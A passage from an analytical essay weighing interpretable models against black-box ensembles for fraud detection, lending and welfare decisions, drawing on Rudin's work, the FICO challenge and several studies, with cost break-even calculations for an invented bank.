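All of this assumes that the readable model catches less fraud. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and that these are often just as accurate, at least on tabular data with meaningful features. One of her examples, a three-rule model that predicts reoffending from age, sex and number of past offences, is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistyped 1 percent of those inputs, more than half of the forms would contain at least one error.

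Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work to build, but argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. She also objects to comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset, because people who can read a model find and fix mistakes in the data. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a semiconductor factory where engineers asked for a small decision tree to predict chip quality. The researchers used information from a neural network to improve the tree's performance by about 13 percent. The tree pointed to certain pressures and acid concentrations, and after an engineer controlled some of these more tightly, the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3 percent. The researchers work for IBM, which produced the software described in the paper, but the example shows a benefit that a comparison of recall would miss.

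Rudin's more recent *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* offers a theoretical reason. In noisy problems, identical cases can have different outcomes. A complex model then fits accidents in the training data and does worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model. Many of these perform about equally well, so some are likely to be readable. The argument holds only if simple models can approximate complex ones reasonably well. It doesn't apply to tasks such as recognising a chair in a photograph, where the label isn't random.

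Fraud is noisy in this sense, since only 60 of the 400 payments in the tree's top leaf were fraudulent. But the theory is about average performance over all cases, and a bank cares mostly about ranking the riskiest 1 percent. Noise is also less of a problem with millions of past payments, because a complex model has more evidence for each pattern it learns. LightGBM's clear lead on real transactions in the RIFF study therefore counts against Rudin's claim, though her claim is about carefully optimised models and the study's rules came from greedy methods. A bank that spent some of the ensemble's 14,000 euros a month on better features and an optimal tree might close part of the gap.

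### The FICO challenge

Rudin's best-known evidence comes from lending. In 2018, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, published data on applications for home equity loans and asked researchers to predict who would repay and to explain their models. According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, an abstract of an article on the challenge, the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, but one team broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model. Arya and colleagues report that IBM also submitted an interpretable model, which consisted of two rules with three conditions each and won first place for the highest score in an empirical evaluation.

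In that evaluation, data scientists saw the explanations without the predictions and had to guess what the model would predict. Their accuracy counted for 70 percent of the score and their speed for 30 percent. This scoring rewards a model that people can imitate quickly, so it isn't surprising that six conditions did well. IBM's rules were 72 percent accurate, compared with about 74 percent for the best models.

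*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, compares models on the same data. Its own model groups 23 features into ten small scores, such as one for length of credit history, and adds them up.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 0.732 | 0.800 |
| CART tree | 0.712 | 0.771 |
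| The method behind IBM's rules | 0.711 | 0.621 |

The additive model matched XGBoost, which supports Rudin's argument. The CART tree's AUC was 0.029 lower. IBM's type of rules had nearly the same accuracy as the tree but a much lower AUC, because a short set of rules gives a yes or no and barely ranks the applicants. The figures for the middle three models use features the researchers had already divided into yes-or-no conditions. With the original features, XGBoost's AUC was only 0.782, so preparing the data made more difference than choosing between XGBoost and the additive model.

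The data also differ from fraud data in ways that help simple models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) notes that the two outcomes were balanced and that each of the 23 features was interpretable. Because about half the applicants defaulted, a lender would have no use for a ranking of the riskiest 1 percent.

### Replies from measured gaps

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), tested both sides of the argument on two public datasets. One was for predicting which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, the other for predicting which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least 645,000 dollars. On overall accuracy, the best black box and the best interpretable model differed by less than 0.01. But schools and tax assessors can act on only some of the cases, so Bell and colleagues also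 measured precision among the top quarter of scores:

| Model | Students | Houses |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | 0.58 | 0.78 |

For students, the best models of each type scored the same, but the decision tree was 19 points behind XGBoost. For houses, the gap between the best models was seven points. A bank that compared the models by accuracy would miss these differences, and it would use a much more extreme cutoff than the top quarter.

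Bell and colleagues asked 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in property to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. On average, participants did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree were the worst at naming the most important feature, often choosing the question at the top whether or not it mattered most. Some participants misunderstood the feature task, and participants spent only about ten minutes on the whole survey, so the study doesn't show what a trained auditor can do with a tree. It does undermine the assumption that people understand a tree just because they can see it.

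Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, write that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's argument. Across 13 datasets, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model with one curve per feature. They also rebuilt each black box's predictions by adding up its SHAP explanations, and this reconstruction scored 0.895. They conclude that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and shows people nearly as much as the interpretable model would. But the reconstruction reproduced only about four fifths of the variation in the black boxes' scores, and an auditor might need to see the rest. The additive model also had no terms for pairs of features, which an explainable boosting machine would have. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their measure doesn't cover auditability or people's ability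 to contest a decision.

The accuracy gap is sometimes tiny. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of network intrusions, reports an F1 of 0.9854 for a single tree and 0.9856 for XGBoost. But the choice of measure matters. On a test set with balanced classes, the tree's false positive rate was 0.97 percent, while a random forest's was 0.23 percent. At the invented bank, that would mean about 960 false alerts a month instead of 225. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026), a study of donated kidneys, interpretable models make some of the decisions and XGBoost makes the rest. The study found that this interpretability reduced predictive power, but describes the loss as modest.

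A bank cannot know in advance how large its accuracy gap will be. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the outcome is a quantity, a dataset's characteristics indicate which method will do best, but the ranking is much less predictable for yes-or-no outcomes such as fraud.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, prefer interpretable models even though they think these may well be less accurate. They would rather accept that loss openly than rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". Their position seems stronger for fraud decisions than Rudin's, because it still holds if the ensemble turns out to catch more fraud.

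Making an already simple model easier to read may also reduce its accuracy less than people expect. In *How Simple Can It Get*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started from a formula that multiplied 42 features together to predict loan defaults. The whole formula was visible, but it was too complex for a person to read. They cut it to a rule with seven features and tried similar reductions on four financial datasets. Removing the weakest features barely reduced predictive performance. The simplest rules remained useful classifiers but ranked cases differently from the original formula, so a bank that simplifies a model should test the simplified version as a new model.

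### Testing in place of reading

Another reply to Rudin is that auditors can test a model without reading it. In the experiment with clinical models, a script that could only query the models for predictions found all 24 planted faults. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* doubts that explainability will solve the accountability problem, and expects more from monitoring and evaluating decisions after they are made.

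In the cost formula, testing shortens the time before somebody notices a fault. If monthly tests cut that time for the ensemble from six months to two, the expected cost of the fault in the earlier example falls from 5,000 to about 1,700 euros a month. The tests are worth running if they cost less than the 3,300 euros a month they save, which is equivalent to about 55 hours of staff time. The rules need many of the same tests, since reading the rules won't reveal unequal error rates.

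Tests find only the kinds of fault somebody thought to look for. Someone reading a tree's rules may notice a problem nobody thought to test for, such as a threshold that matches the monthly payment of a particular benefit. The bank should therefore count the ability to audit in the tree's favor only for faults that tests would miss and readers would catch. If the tree's auditors can't name one from the past two years, this advantage should count for little.

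### A card block that the customer can reverse

*Transparent AI* (2025) advises that an organisation can put accuracy first where individual errors are manageable, and accept a less accurate model where people need to understand the reasoning. The formula leads to similar choices for fraud, but it also includes the harm to victims when the bank misses a fraud.

When the bank blocks a card payment until the customer confirms it in an app, no analyst is involved, and a wrongful block might cost 5 euros. Even rules that avoided all 990 wrongful blocks would then save less than 5,000 euros, compared with the ensemble's 14,000 euros, so the ensemble is clearly the better choice at these costs.

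The cost depends on customers being able to confirm, and some will be abroad without a signal or have a new phone. If one in ten can't confirm, and each of those cases costs 100 euros, the average rises to 14.50 euros and the break-even number falls to about 970, which is still nearly all of the false alerts. The bank should measure how many customers fail to confirm within ten minutes and give them another way to do so, which would help more than changing the model. The European bank that uses XGBoost blocks some payments automatically and sends others to analysts, depending on the score and the amount. Such a bank should calculate the costs of these two decisions separately.

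### A transfer held for human review

Fraudulent transfers are larger, at 2,155 euros each, so the 70 extra frauds are worth about 151,000 euros a month. That is far more than the rules could save by preventing wrongful flags at 50 euros each. Even if the bank counted only its own 15 percent of the losses, the rules would have to prevent about 450 wrongful flags a month to make up the difference.

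The analyst experiments didn't test tree paths, so the bank shouldn't assume that readable reasons will speed up reviews. It should also account for the cost of delays. An hour's hold may cost almost nothing, but a hold that makes a house purchase fall through could cost thousands, so analysts should see urgent payments first.

An explainable boosting machine is another readable option besides a shallow tree. Suppose it catches 230 of the 1,000 frauds, 20 fewer than the ensemble. At 2,155 euros each, those 20 are worth 43,100 euros a month, but a one-month difference of that size could easily be chance. If the gap disappears when the bank tests more months, the bank can use the readable model at no measurable cost. If it persists, the bank has a good reason to use the ensemble, with a tested explanation for each alert and a tree or an additive model as a benchmark.

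### An account closure or a benefit investigation

Suppose the bank uses its model to choose accounts to close, and the ensemble's advantage is still worth 14,000 euros a month. If the bank wrongly closes 50 accounts a month at a cost of 2,000 euros each, the tree has to prevent only seven of those closures to break even.

Readability is also more likely to prevent mistakes here, because an investigator has time to use it. Rudin points out that people often have to combine a score with information that isn't in the database. If an investigator learns that a customer has just sold a car, they can see which condition of a rule the sale explains. With an ensemble's score, it is hard to tell how much the sale should lower the risk. With either model, the bank should use the score only to open the investigation, and close the account on evidence it could show a court.

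For a welfare agency, the main risk is a fault that lasts for years. If an agency scores 30,000 people and an ensemble finds 20 more overpayments a year than a tree, worth 1,000 euros each, the ensemble's advantage is 20,000 euros a year. The Dutch government announced 61 million euros in compensation after DUO had scored more than 350,000 students, or about 174 euros per student. At that rate, a failure at this agency would cost 5.2 million euros, without counting the harm that the compensation was meant to repair. The tree is then cheaper if it lowers the yearly chance of such a failure by 0.4 percentage points. That is a small reduction, but DUO's score was also readable and still failed, so the agency would benefit only if somebody compared the groups and acted on the result.

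The agency also has to count investigations of people who did nothing wrong. If an ensemble found more overpayments in the same number of investigations, fewer innocent people would be investigated. The formula therefore doesn't rule out an ensemble for benefits, but the agency would need good evidence that the ensemble is more accurate and the capacity to audit it. In the EU, the agency would also have to meet the duties for high-risk systems from December 2027.

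### What to document

Rudin once proposed that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. No such duty applies to the invented bank, but it can adopt the idea. Its record of the decision should let a new auditor redo the calculation, and could contain:

- the decision that the model supports, what happens to a flagged customer, and how quickly staff can reverse a mistake
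- the recall of the best readable model and the best ensemble at the same false positive rate, with the range for the difference and the dates of the test data
- the loss per fraud and the cost of a wrongful flag, with the name of the person who estimated each and the evidence for it
- the break-even number, and why the bank thinks that auditing will or won't reach it
- the results for each group of customers, and the faults that the tests can and can't find
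- the alternatives that the bank rejected, and who approved the choice

Someone outside the fraud team, such as the staff who handle complaints, should estimate the cost of a wrongful flag. A fraud team gets credit for stopping fraud, so it has little reason to set that cost high.

### What should reopen the choice

The record should state how small the accuracy gap can get before the bank reconsiders its choice. Suppose the bank believes that auditing the rules would prevent 100 wrongful flags a month, saving 5,000 euros. At 200 euros per fraud, the ensemble has to catch at least 25 more frauds a month than the rules to make up for that. If the gap stays below 25 for three months, the bank should go back to the rules. To keep measuring the gap, it can run the rules alongside the ensemble without acting on their flags, but analysts would need to review a sample of the payments that only the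 rules flag.

Changes in the costs matter as much as changes in the gap. If thieves move from card payments to large transfers, the loss per fraud may rise tenfold. If the bank hires or loses analysts, it needs a different threshold. Butler and colleagues calculate a set of good settings in advance, so that staff can switch when the number of available investigators changes. They also expect fraudsters to probe the system and cluster just below the threshold, so a rise in confirmed fraud there is another reason to test both models again.

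The bank should reconsider its choice of model whenever it puts a score to a new use. If it uses a score approved for reversible card blocks to select accounts to close, the cost of a mistake could rise from 5 euros to 2,000, which would lower the break-even number from 2,800 to seven. The bank should also reconsider if a group's error rate moves outside the range in the last audit, if a vendor changes the model, or if a court or supervisor asks for reasons that the bank can't give. Supervisors' expectations may change too. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, regulators may have to find a middle ground between performance and explainability so that financial firms can keep adopting AI.

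A bank that chose the rules should also check once a year whether anyone has audited them. If nobody has questioned a threshold or traced a complaint to a rule in that time, the bank has missed 70 frauds a month for an ability it didn't use.
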